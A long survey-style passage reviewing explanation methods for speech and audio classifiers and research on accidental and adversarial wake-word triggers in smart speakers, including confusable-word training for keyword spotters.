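It is hard to tell from one heat map what is typical of a network. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, borrowed a solution from brain research, where scientists average many recordings of the response to one stimulus so that unrelated activity cancels out. Their network had 11 convolutional layers and transcribed speech letter by letter. They computed a profile, called a GradNAP, for each phoneme.

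1. Centre each example at the moment that mattered most for the predicted letter.
2. Average the spectrograms, or the activations of one layer, over all examples of the phoneme.
3. Subtract the average over the whole dataset, which leaves what is special about this phoneme.
4. Multiply the result by the average gradient, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that regions with little influence on the prediction fade out.

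The profiles of the vowels in "father" and "cat" both had a strong band near 700 Hz. The second band was near 1,200 Hz for "father" and 1,900 Hz for "cat", as a phonetician would expect. The profile of t showed a sudden drop in energy at all frequencies. The vowel bands were wider than real formants, probably because the average combined many speakers.

Krug and Stober also applied activation maximisation to the five second-layer neurons that responded most to the vowel of "cat". The synthesised input had strong energy near 700 and 1,900 Hz, matching the average of real speech. In deeper layers the synthesised inputs were repetitive and unnatural, and Krug and Stober left them out of the paper as too hard to interpret.

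*Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) adapted gradients, relevance propagation and SHAP to the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. SHAP measures how much each part of the input changes the output when it is added to different combinations of the other parts.

### Vowels, hisses and bursts in a modern recogniser

The most detailed phonetic study is *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025). Its 113-million-parameter recogniser has a Conformer, which processes the sound with convolution and attention, and a decoder, which produces the text piece by piece. The researchers grouped spectrogram cells by energy, which tends to keep a harmonic or a patch of noise together. They then masked each sentence 20,000 times, hiding each group with a probability of one half. For each word, they called the highest-scoring 3% of cells salient.

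The recordings came from TIMIT, a set of American English sentences read aloud, with the start and end of every phoneme marked. The group used the 2,191 recordings that the recogniser had transcribed without error. They first measured how much of each phoneme's duration contained at least one salient cell. For vowels, the share was close to 100%. For sibilants, the sharp hisses such as s and sh, it was above the average for whole words, while for the softer f, v and the th of "thin" it was below. In plosives such as t and k, the release was more salient than the closure before it, when the mouth is shut and there is often silence.

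They then checked how often the salient cells included the frequency that phoneticians consider distinctive.

| Frequency checked | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First formant, average of all vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Strongest frequency of sh | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Strongest frequency of s | 48.5% | 54.5% |
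| Strongest frequency of f | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| Strongest frequency in the burst of t | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Strongest frequency in the burst of p | 22.1% | 22.0% |

People also rely mainly on the first two formants to identify a vowel. For the vowel of "yes", the match was better than average, at 90.4% for the first formant and 93.3% for the second in men's speech.

Some of these percentages are weak evidence. A three-second sentence has about 300 frames of 80 bands, or 24,000 cells, so the top 3% is 720 cells. If all of them fell within a word lasting 0.3 seconds, they would make up 30% of its cells. The 29% match for the fourth formant would then be no better than chance, while the matches for the first two formants would be far above it. The 720 cells would also average 24 per frame, so a vowel could easily reach nearly 100% coverage. The differences between phonemes are therefore more informative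 than the percentages themselves.

Fucci and colleagues suggest that the recogniser captures men's vowels better than women's. Measurement could explain some of the gap, because the harmonics of a higher voice are further apart, which makes its formants harder to locate. The recogniser also predicts each piece of text partly from the preceding words, so it may rely less on a sound that the context already suggests. A keyword spotter has no preceding text, so it might depend on different sounds. Because the study used only correct transcriptions, it can't show which sounds cause mistakes.

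*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses the same masking method as a reference for evaluating attention, the internal weights that researchers often interpret as showing which parts of the audio a model relies on.

### Reading a heat map of sound

A heat map is easier to read over a photograph than over a spectrogram. If the colour covers a dog's ear in a photograph, the viewer sees an ear. On a spectrogram, it might cover a patch at 1,800 Hz lasting 80 milliseconds, which only someone who can read spectrograms would recognise as the second formant of the e in "yes". The heat map shows which part of the spectrogram the network relied on, but the viewer still has to work out what that part sounds like.

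One solution is to add labels. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) pools the scores within each phoneme and keeps only the few most important phonemes, so the explanation is a short list of speech sounds. Some labels will be wrong, because the phoneme boundaries come from a recogniser that gets 24.6% of phonemes wrong. *Beyond saliency* (2025) compares the most salient stretches of a speech recording with acoustic cues that experts associate with each emotion.

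The alternative is to play the important part of the recording. Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*, turned heat maps into filters that keep only the components of a recording that contributed to the decision. However, a network can also rely on the absence of a sound, which a listener can't hear in the filtered recording. If a spotter accepts "no" partly because no hiss follows the vowel, a heat map can mark the empty region, but playing that region won't reveal why it mattered.

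### Explanations that people can listen to

*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home monitor that reports an alarm while a dog barks and a baby cries. The user would want to hear the sound that triggered the report.

1. Learn a dictionary W of spectral patterns from the training recordings, so that each spectrogram X is approximately WH, where H records when each pattern is active.
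2. Train a second network, the interpreter, to estimate H from the classifier's hidden layers. Its estimate has to rebuild the recording and also predict the classifier's output.
3. For a particular decision, multiply each pattern's overall activation by its weight for the predicted class, and keep the patterns that score above a threshold.
4. Filter the recording to keep those patterns, and convert the result to sound with the phase of the original.

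The weights in step 3 belong to the interpreter. It has learned to give the classifier's answers but could reach them for different reasons.

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, removed the dictionary and put the classifier itself into the training. In their method, L-MAC, a decoder reads the classifier's four deepest layers and produces a mask M, which has a value near 0 or 1 for every cell of the full spectrogram. If y is the classifier's original answer and L the error relative to that answer, training minimises

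λ₁ L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λ₂ L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M),

where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. The first term rewards a mask if the classifier gives the same answer to the part that the mask keeps. The second rewards it if the classifier no longer gives that answer to the rest, and R(M) favours small masks. The original phase then turns the masked spectrogram into sound. The mask applies to the full spectrogram even if the classifier uses mel bands, so nobody has to reconstruct a waveform from the mel bands.

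Borrowing the phase of the whole mixture still causes artefacts. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the spectrogram mask with a network that works directly on the waveform to separate overlapping sounds. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extended L-MAC to classifiers that match sounds with written descriptions.

One test of fidelity is to run the classifier on the extracted sound and check whether it predicts the same class as it did for the original recording. The table shows how often this happened for a network that recognises 50 kinds of everyday sound.

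| Method | Recordings like the training data | Mixtures of two recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 7% | 12% |
| Integrated gradients | 13% | 26% |
| Listen to Interpret | 15% | 35% |
| L-MAC | 42% | 81% |
| LMAC-TD, best setting | 91% | 87% |

L-MAC and LMAC-TD are trained to do almost exactly what this test measures, whereas gradient maps were not designed to extract sounds. LMAC-TD outperforms L-MAC by a large margin on one set of recordings and a small margin on the other. On that second set, L-MAC raised the classifier's confidence more than LMAC-TD did.

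High fidelity could also arise because the mask creates the keyword's pattern. Noise has energy in every cell of a spectrogram, so a flexible mask could produce the pattern of a "yes" from a noisy recording that contains none. The classifier would label the result "yes", but the pattern would come from the decoder, as in activation maximisation with a strong prior.

Nineteen people rated each method's extracts from nine recordings on a scale of 1 to 100, judging how well each extract matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted class and how good it sounded, and they preferred LMAC-TD. But Parekh and colleagues had already warned that a classifier may respond to only part of an object's sound, so a faithful explanation may be incomplete. Listeners who know the class will probably rate a complete, clean bark higher than the short fragment the network relied on.

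### Objections and replies in 2026

Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026) object in *AnomSep* that a classifier may not make the same decision when given only the extracted sound, so a person who hears only the extract may be unable to judge the original decision. They didn't test this, but the table above supports them. On recordings like the training data, the classifier changed its answer for 58% of L-MAC's extracts and 9% of LMAC-TD's.

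Their own system, which detects unusual sounds for security staff, avoids the problem by reversing the order. It first separates the unusual sound from the normal background, then uses the energy of the separated sound as its alarm score. Staff hear exactly the waveform that produced the score, but this doesn't explain why the separation network classed a given sound as unusual. A keyword spotter could do the same by extracting a possible "yes", scoring only the extract and saving it for playback.

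Another objection is that explanations may vary between models. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* by training wav2vec 2.0 nine times on the same data with different random seeds. The nine models agreed on nearly every answer. But when two models were given the same recording, the top 20% of their attribution scores mostly overlapped by less than 60%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Averaging the scores over each word did not improve the overlap.

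The one exception was when the task was to identify the action, object or location in a spoken command, and the researchers masked whole words instead of tiny slices. Agreement was then much higher. The answers in this task depend on particular words, so there is little room for disagreement. No method was consistently reliable when the task was to identify the speaker or the speaker's gender, where clues are spread over the whole recording.

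Shen and colleagues assume that copies of a model trained the same way use similar cues, so they treat disagreement as a fault in the attribution method. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) think equally accurate models can rely on different cues, so an explanation may be faithful to one model and still be a poor guide to the task. Disagreement could have either cause or both, and low agreement alone can't show which. One could add a known cue to the training data and check whether the heat maps highlight it for every copy.

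Madabushi and colleagues work with recordings of poultry, in which a model may use the hum of a ventilator as a sign of disease. They keep the cells that several of four models mark as important, then shift each model's map of important cells in time by a random amount and measure the agreement again. The maps agree on a steady hum as much after the shifts as before, so they reject it, while agreement on a brief call disappears. This test wouldn't catch every shortcut in a keyword spotter. If four spotters all recognised "yes" by its final hiss alone, their maps would agree at one brief moment and the hiss would pass.

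Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, looked for shortcuts by combining explanations from many recordings. They trained classifiers on data in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned such a shortcut, as tests on recordings without the accompanying sound confirmed. The researchers then extracted the most important moments from 30 recordings per class, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept the descriptions on which at least three models agreed. This exposed three of the four shortcuts, including the applause classifier's reliance on laughter. It missed the fourth, describing wind only as "continuous sound". Current captioning models would probably struggle with a phonetic shortcut, since one of them described the syllable "ba" as a man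 speaking.

### Cues that are encoded but not used

A layer encodes a cue if another program can recover the cue from the layer's activations. The network uses the cue if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the network's output. A network can easily encode a cue without using it, but it can't use a cue that it has lost.

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven audio-language models on recordings of people whose hands were in ice water or, for comparison, warm water. The speakers read neutral sentences, so only their voices could reveal pain, and also stated their pain level aloud. The models detected pain in the neutral sentences no better than chance. When the speakers stated the level, one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, was right 98.8% of the time.

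That model's activations nevertheless contained the information. A small classifier trained on activations from the first encoder block detected pain in the neutral sentences with 74.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Classifiers trained on deeper layers were less accurate. Written descriptions of the relevant acoustic cues improved the models' performance at choosing which of two recordings came from a person in pain by up to 32 percentage points.

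Early layers change the sound only slightly, so almost anything audible may be recoverable from them. A small classifier might recover the speaker's pitch from the first layer of a keyword spotter even if pitch had no effect on the "yes" score. Likewise, speech decoded from a layer shows what that layer preserves, but not what later layers do with it. To test whether the network uses a cue, one has to change it, as Becker and colleagues did when they stretched the frequency axis.

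### Attribution on keyword spotters

Few published attribution studies examine keyword spotters. Apart from work on which sounds in "Alexa" lead to false accepts, the closest are the spoken-digit study and the spoken-command study. The command study found only whole-word masking reliable, but that method is of little use when a recording contains a single word. The natural unit for a spotter is the phoneme, and nobody has shown that masking phonemes gives equally stable results.

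"Yes" has three phonemes, so keeping or masking each one gives eight versions of a recording. A small spotter could quickly score all 32,352 versions of the 4,044 recordings of "yes" in Speech Commands. The eight scores for each recording would show whether detection requires the vowel and the hiss together or whether either one is enough. Silencing a phoneme also creates an abrupt gap that few real recordings contain, so the test would be worth repeating with each phoneme replaced by noise or by a sound from another word.

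## What confusable words reveal about wake-word detectors

Most methods for studying a network need its activations, its gradients or at least its scores, which the makers of commercial wake-word detectors don't publish. But anyone can play a sound to a smart speaker and see whether its light comes on. Each test shows whether the detector accepts that sound, and words that barely trigger it or barely fail to show the limits of what it accepts.

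Playing the same recording several times turns this yes-or-no answer into a rough measurement. The sound reaches the detector slightly differently each time, because the background noise varies and the frames start at different points. If s(x) is the usual score of a sound x, ε the random variation and τ the threshold, the chance of a response is

P(response) = P(s(x) + ε ≥ τ).

A sound that wakes the speaker ten times out of ten probably scores well above the threshold, while one that wakes it five times out of ten scores close to the threshold.

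### Accidental triggers of smart speakers

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, searched for accidental triggers, which are sounds that a voice assistant mistakes for its wake word. They put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, attached a light sensor to each speaker's indicator light, and played 13 days of television shows, newscasts and recorded speech twice. For each apparent trigger, they replayed a short excerpt ten times. Two reviewers then discarded every case where someone had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

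Many of the remaining triggers sounded like the wake word. The "Alexa" detector accepted "a lesson", "Computer" accepted "commuter", "Hey Siri" accepted "a city" and "OK Google" accepted "OK, cool". A news report on the study, *More than 1,000 Phrases Will Accidentally Awaken Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant*, adds less obvious ones, such as "unacceptable" for "Alexa" and "tobacco" for "Echo". On the same audio, Microsoft's Cortana had 197 accidental triggers, while "Alexa" had 99 and "Hey Siri" had 8.

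The 2020 paper announced a dataset of more than 1,000 verified triggers, and the press repeated that number. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), gives more than 350, which is probably the safer figure to quote.

The group also gained access to the software of one Amazon Echo and could see its thresholds. The Echo accepts a sound that scores above 0.57 and records anything between 0.1 and 0.57 as a "near miss". While it is playing music or in a call, it lowers the threshold to 0.43, so it accepts more sounds with the same network. Dorothea Kolossa, one of the researchers, said in a statement that manufacturers make the devices forgiving on purpose because users expect to be understood.

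A larger recogniser on the manufacturer's servers then checks each detection. It rejected about half of the accidental triggers overall, and all but 8 of Cortana's 197. The assistant answers only if both the small network and the larger recogniser accept the sound, so the light on the speaker is better evidence of the small network's errors than the assistant's replies are.

Noises rarely triggered the detectors. Six hours of environmental noise produced no triggers, though a car horn in *The Simpsons* triggered the detector for "Alexa" and a ringing phone in another show triggered the one for "Amazon".

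Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, ran a similar experiment with 134 hours of television in the United States and Britain. The worst case was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words spoken. Most false activations did not recur when the group played the shows again, and many did not clearly resemble the wake word. By contrast, about three-quarters of the triggers that Schönherr and colleagues found for Amazon and Google speakers worked at least four times out of ten. However, Schönherr's group had already removed any sound that never worked again on replay, so their list leaves out many sounds at the edge of the accepted set.

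Recent work suggests that false activations are still a problem. In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), human annotators labelled 1,309 of 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant as unintended, though the sample was selected and does not give the rate in ordinary use. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) tested small keyword spotters for drones, and every version still responded to 4 to 6% of spoken words that were not commands.

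### Different recordings of the same word

A detector accepts particular sounds rather than a phrase such as "a lesson", which people can say in countless ways. *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* (Siegert, 2021) shows how much this variation matters. Schönherr and colleagues had found 89 phrases that woke Amazon's speakers when synthetic voices said them. Siegert had 76 people record these phrases at home and played the 5,251 usable recordings to an Echo Dot. Only 150, just under 3%, woke it.

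Recording quality, speaking rate, age and sex did not explain which people triggered the smart speaker. The clearest difference was that pitch generally varied more in the recordings of people who triggered it than in those of people who never did. Siegert had expected the opposite, because earlier research describes people's speech to machines as flatter. Most of the volunteers were not native speakers of English, and they used whatever microphone they had, so the link with pitch needs a more controlled test.

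Siegert's result also limits what a list of confusable words can show. The natural measure for a word w is the share of its recordings that the detector accepts,

A(w) = P(s(x) ≥ τ | x is a recording of w),

and this depends on whose recordings one uses. A single synthetic voice can put a word on the list although few people would ever trigger the detector with it. It can also miss a word that would work in another voice.

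### Phonemes as a scale for near-misses

Phonemes provide a simple scale for how close two words are. The usual measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other. "Yes" and "yet", for example, are one substitution apart. Schönherr and colleagues used a weighted version,

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N,

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted phonemes, s, d and i are the costs of each kind of change, and N is the number of phonemes.

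They set the costs by experiment. Ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers, which produced 826 triggers. They then looked for costs that ranked these triggers among the words closest to the wake word. In a more advanced version, the cost also depended on the phonemes involved. To estimate the cost of deleting a particular vowel, for example, they removed it from the transcript of a recording and measured how much worse the speech recogniser's match between the two became.

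The table shows how many of the 100 words nearest to each wake word were triggers. The group chose the weights for each wake word using data from the other wake words.

| Wake word | Triggers | Found with equal costs | Found with phoneme-dependent costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" | 52 | 9 | 24 |
| "Computer" | 75 | 17 | 32 |
| "Echo" | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| "Amazon" | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| "Cortana" | 45 | 13 | 10 |

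A hundred words picked at random would contain, on average, about 0.1 of the 52 "Alexa" triggers, so even the unweighted distance does far better than chance. The weights improve it for all of Amazon's wake words but make it worse for "Cortana", perhaps because Microsoft's detector depends on different sounds. In the final version, an inserted phoneme adds only about a sixth as much to the distance as a substituted one, so an extra sound evidently interferes with detection much less than a wrong or missing one.

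But the table covers only 255 of the 826 triggers. Before fitting the weights, the group removed every trigger that no choice of weights could place among the nearest 500 words. Some of the other 571 may have sounded more like a device's second wake phrase, since the Google and Microsoft speakers each had two. Still, phonetic distance explains only part of what these detectors accept.

The scale also depends on the language people speak near the device. The German phrase "Am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") resembles "Amazon" and is common in weather forecasts. The Mandarin word for "big brother", *dàgē*, often triggered "Echo". In English, "Echo" had fewer accidental triggers than the longer "Hey Cortana". Schönherr and colleagues conclude that how different a wake word sounds from common words matters as well as its length.

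### What FakeWake found

*FakeWake* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021) looked for words that a detector accepts although they sound unlike the wake word. An automated search played synthetic speech to eight English and Chinese smart speakers and gradually refined the candidates, favouring those that woke the device and were phonetically far from its wake word. It found 965 such words, ranging from 52 for "Hey Siri" to 322 for Alibaba's AliGenie. The total includes words that woke the device only once in ten attempts, and all 965 were found using one synthetic voice, played 20 centimetres from the device in a quiet room.

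The group asked 33 volunteers to compare the 20 most distant words for each speaker with the real wake word, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). Most averages were above 3. Xiaomi's speaker averaged above 4, but the Echo averaged only around 3, the middle of the scale. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) reports that people could mistake the successful fake wake words in its own tests for the real ones. These findings are compatible because FakeWake's volunteers rated only the most distant words.

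Edit distance did not separate the accepted words from the rejected ones, because its distribution was similar in both groups. The table above makes a different comparison, so it does not contradict this result. Most of the 50,000 dictionary words sound nothing like "Alexa", so edit distance easily rules them out. FakeWake's search, however, favoured accepted words that were far from the wake word, which removed much of the difference that edit distance could have detected. Edit distance is therefore reasonable for sorting a whole dictionary but poor at predicting whether a borderline word will be accepted.

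To predict more accurately which words each smart speaker would accept as its wake word, Chen and colleagues trained a simple decision-tree model on the words' phonemes. It was more than 90% accurate for most speakers. They then used SHAP to score how much each phoneme contributed to the predictions. For most speakers, a short fragment of the wake word contributed most. For "Alexa" it was the "ks" sound of the x, for Xiaomi's *xiǎo ài tóng xué* it was "ai", and for AliGenie's *tiān māo jīng líng* it was "ian".

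The scores describe the decision trees, which may not work like the detector they imitate, but the accidental triggers support the result for "Alexa". "Unacceptable" and "unlike some", which both contain the sound "ks", woke the "Alexa" detector in the other studies. So did "collects" and "all acts of", which have only a t between the k and the s. "A lesson" also woke it but has no k, so "ks" isn't strictly necessary. It can't be sufficient either, or "box" and "books" would wake the speaker too.

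Testing a detector with confusable words is a form of attribution that doesn't require access to the network. Comparing the words it accepts shows which part stayed the same as the rest changed, whereas a heat map shows which part of one recording affected the score. In one respect this evidence is more direct than a heat map, because the detector received every test word through its microphone as a complete sound, with no silenced gaps or blanked spectrogram cells.

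Chen and colleagues also tried retraining a detector on words it had wrongly accepted. They could not retrain the commercial ones, so they used an open-source detector for "Alexa". Retraining reduced the share of 49,822 other words it accepted from 22.89% to 0.25%, and it also missed slightly fewer real recordings of "Alexa". However, the original detector had learned from only 296 recordings of the keyword and 399 of human and background noise, so it had little chance to learn which words to reject. A commercial detector would probably improve much less.

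### Training on misspelt keywords

*GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) generates near-misses systematically instead of searching for them. It inserts, deletes or replaces letters in the phrase "Hey Google", swapping vowels only for vowels and consonants only for consonants. One edit might give "Hey Poogle" and three might give "Hevy Gologlu". A speech synthesiser reads out the results, imitating the voices and intonation of real recordings, and the detector learns to reject them.

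Editing phonemes would control the sound more directly, but it would require a program that converts spelling to phonemes and a synthesiser that reads phonetic symbols well, and the group did not want the quality of either to affect the results. Editing letters is less precise, because an extra g in "Google" might not change the pronunciation, while another single letter might change a whole syllable.

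The detector had about 320,000 parameters and was trained only on synthetic audio. In the versions trained on confusable phrases, these phrases replaced 10% of the negative examples. The group compared the versions by AUC, the area under the curve of correct detections against false accepts. AUC equals the probability that a random recording of "Hey Google" scores higher than a random negative example, so a perfect detector would get 100% and guessing would get 50%.

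| Confusable phrases in training | Ordinary speech | Synthetic misspellings with three edits | Real recordings of confusable phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Hand-picked English phrases | 99.57% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Misspellings with one edit | 99.61% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Misspellings with three edits | 99.63% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 61% improvement on synthetic misspellings, although the AUC rose by only 1.9 points. They measured the change in the area above the curve, which represents the errors. It shrank from 3.1% to 1.2%, and

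(3.1 − 1.2) / 3.1 ≈ 0.61.

Training reduced how often a misspelling outscored a genuine "Hey Google" from about 31 to about 12 in every 1,000 comparisons. Performance on ordinary speech hardly changed.

The same synthesiser produced the training and test misspellings, so the detector could have learned some of the synthesiser's quirks. But the improvement carried over to recordings of real people saying real confusable phrases, where the area above the curve also fell by about half. On those recordings, the misspellings worked as well as the hand-picked phrases, even though the group had made the hand-picked phrases from the test's own transcripts.

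The most surprising number in the table is 91.7%, the result of training on hand-picked phrases. That training made the detector much worse at rejecting misspellings than training without any confusable phrases. Too few examples can't be the reason, because there were 3,779 hand-picked examples and only 433 single-edit misspellings.

A more likely explanation is that the hand-picked phrases covered too few of the sounds close to the keyword. They were phrases that users might plausibly say, so they were all made of real English words. A detector can learn to reject "Okay, poodle" by recognising "poodle", without learning what distinguishes "Google" from other similar sounds. It could then still accept nonsense such as "Hey Poogle". The 433 misspellings cover similar sounds more evenly because they include changes to every part of the keyword. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation,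 but another of their experiments is consistent with it. Training on 10,000 different misspellings gave an error area 58% smaller than training on only 10, while the number of edits per misspelling mattered less.

### Other experiments with synthetic words

Jia, Cai and colleagues had already tried this idea in Mandarin in *Training Wake Word Detection with Synthesized Speech Data on Confusion Words* (2020). They synthesised 12 patterns of words similar to "ni hao, mi ya" ("Hello, Mia") in 10,000 voices. They set each detector's threshold to allow one false alarm an hour and counted how many genuine keywords it missed. When the test included the confusable words, the original detector missed every genuine keyword, because keeping the confusable words out required an extremely strict threshold. The best version missed 0.083% of genuine keywords.

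This result probably overstates how much the detector learned about words. The test used new voices but the same 12 patterns as the training data. Also, the keywords were all real recordings and the confusable words were all synthetic, so the detector could have told them apart by the sound of the synthesiser. *GraphemeAug* avoided this problem by training on synthetic keywords as well.

Another version in the same study is more convincing because it used no synthetic speech. Jia and colleagues replaced 40% to 60% of each real keyword recording with noise and trained the detector to reject the damaged recordings. The miss rate fell from 100% to 18.4%. The detector had apparently been accepting words that contained only part of the keyword, and it learned from the damaged recordings to require more. FakeWake's short fragments suggest that commercial detectors had the same weakness.

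In *LLM-Synth4KWS*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to detectors that let users choose their own keyword. Users had told them that these detectors have trouble telling apart words that share a vowel, such as "blue" and "glue". The researchers asked a language model for 100 words for each of the 20 English vowels, synthesised the words in many voices, and trained the detector to separate words within each vowel group.

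They also report an AUC, but theirs is the area under a curve of missed keywords against false accepts, so lower is better. On Speech Commands, the average within vowel groups fell from 0.915% to 0.812%, while the figure for all words together fell only from 0.490% to 0.472%. At thresholds strict enough to accept fewer than 1% of wrong words, the retrained detector was slightly worse than the original, which is a serious drawback for a device that processes speech all day.

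One vowel group, which contains "three" and "tree", got worse, and Zhu and colleagues traced this mostly to those two words. Their synthesiser probably makes the two sound nearly identical, but the training still forced the detector to tell them apart. "Tree" was also one of the three words that drifted towards other words when the Finnish group synthesised commands.

Similar-sounding phrases are still hard for the newest systems to tell apart. *CORD-KWS* (Gundluru, Arigala and Kodukula, 2026) tests a detector on pairs of phrases taken from audiobooks. The detector's equal error rate is 0.43% for phrases that sound different and 9.64% for phrases that sound alike. Even the 9.64% figure may understate the difficulty. In *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (2026), every system compared misses more than 80% of the genuine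 keywords on near-identical pairs when the threshold is set to let through only 1% of wrong phrases.

Gundluru and colleagues also found that, in a smaller version of their detector, adding negative examples chosen by phoneme edit distance reduced the error on similar phrases from 14.94% to 13.66%. Training it to output the phonemes in order reduced the error further, to 12.74%. The detector combines its frames in a way that ignores their order, so without this extra task, its training put little direct pressure on it to distinguish the keyword from the same sounds in a different order.

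### Why edits help in training

Edited keywords make good training data even though edit distance is a poor guide to what a detector accepts. Predicting which words the detector will accept is a different problem from teaching it to reject them.

Edit distance predicts poorly because it counts every change equally, even though some changes affect the detector much more than others. Changing the first vowel of "Alexa" and changing the k each count as one edit, but if the detector depends mainly on "ks", only changing the k is likely to make it reject the word. Schönherr and colleagues' weights correct for part of this problem, and FakeWake's decision trees correct for more of it.

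Training doesn't need such a predictor, because the detector itself shows which examples matter. With the usual training loss, an example changes the network in proportion to

∂L/∂z = p − y,

where z is the raw score for the keyword, p the resulting probability, and y is 1 for the keyword and 0 for anything else. A misspelling that the detector accepts with a probability of 0.9 therefore pushes z down 90 times as hard as one with a probability of 0.01. The training set can include plenty of misspellings that the detector already rejects, since they have almost no effect. It only has to include enough of those it wrongly accepts, and editing every part of the keyword produces them without anyone knowing in advance which part the detector relies on.

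### Near-misses in images

Image classifiers also confuse similar classes, but researchers have no equivalent of phonemes for measuring how similar two classes are. Nguyen and colleagues' image for "hartebeest" also raised the score for "impala". Both animals have horns, hooves and brown coats, but there is no agreed list of parts for counting the differences between them. Comparing images pixel by pixel does not solve this, because shifting a photograph slightly changes many pixels but leaves the animal the same.

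An image version of *GraphemeAug* would need someone to decide which features to edit, such as the shape of the horns, and a generator that could change one feature without altering the others. With a keyword, a short program can list every one-letter edit. The results are also easy to report, because a reader can see that "unacceptable" contains the "ks" sound of "Alexa" without hearing a recording or learning to read a spectrogram.

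However, a search through words can find only sounds made of phonemes. It won't find the car horn that woke "Alexa" or noise-like sounds such as the unrecognisable metamers, and it doesn't capture the differences in pitch that Siegert measured. Near-misses do show the boundary between the spoken words a detector accepts and those it rejects, and spoken words cause most everyday false alarms.

### Confusions that people share

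A detector that mistakes "tree" for "three" may be doing no worse than a person would with the same recording. Jeon (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings*, defines the similarity of two words in a way that helps to separate such cases. Imagine collecting recordings of "crater" and "creator" from so many people that some recordings of the first are exactly identical to recordings of the second. With n recordings of one word, m of the other and p identical pairs, the similarity is

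p / (n + m).

If there are 9 recordings of "crater" and 11 of "creator", and 4 pairs with one recording of each word are identical, the similarity of the two words is 4/20, or 0.2. No listener or network can tell identical recordings apart by sound alone, so anyone who has to choose a word will get at least one of each pair wrong. The similarity is therefore the lowest error rate that any system could achieve on these recordings, and any errors above that rate are due to the detector.

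Nobody can collect enough recordings to measure this directly. Jeon estimates it with a network that turns each recording into a point in space, so that recordings of one word form a cluster. If the clusters are round and all the same size, the similarity of two words is at most

½ exp(−d² / 8σ²),

where d is the distance between the centres of the clusters and σ their spread. Jeon uses such distances to predict how easily people's everyday words will be confused with a wake word. But the estimate comes from another network, which may have peculiarities of its own, so a comparison with people still requires listeners.

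The existing studies only partly provide that comparison. In the accidental-trigger study, two people confirmed that every trigger was something other than the wake word, but they heard the whole scene and sometimes had subtitles, so their reviews don't show that only the detectors were confused by the sounds. A person who hears "she taught me a lesson" knows from the sentence that nobody said "Alexa", whereas a detector works from a short stretch of sound. FakeWake's volunteers knew the wake word and judged how different each sound was from it, so they never had to recognise a word.

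A fairer test would be to cut each accepted sound out of its context, play it among real recordings of the wake word, and ask people who had not been told the wake word to write down what they heard. Similar sound would largely explain the confusion if many of them wrote "Alexa" for a clipped "a lesson", but not if they wrote "unacceptable" for the other trigger, which would be a detector error. The test could also include the misspellings from *GraphemeAug*, some of which may sound exactly like "Hey Google".

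The distinction also matters for training. Users lose nothing when a detector learns to reject a sound that only it mistakes for the keyword. But if people also hear the keyword in that sound, this training may make the detector miss real keywords. Zhang and colleagues warn that misspellings too close to the original can cause this problem. It probably also occurred when Zhu and colleagues trained their detector to separate the synthetic words "three" and "tree", which sounded almost the same.
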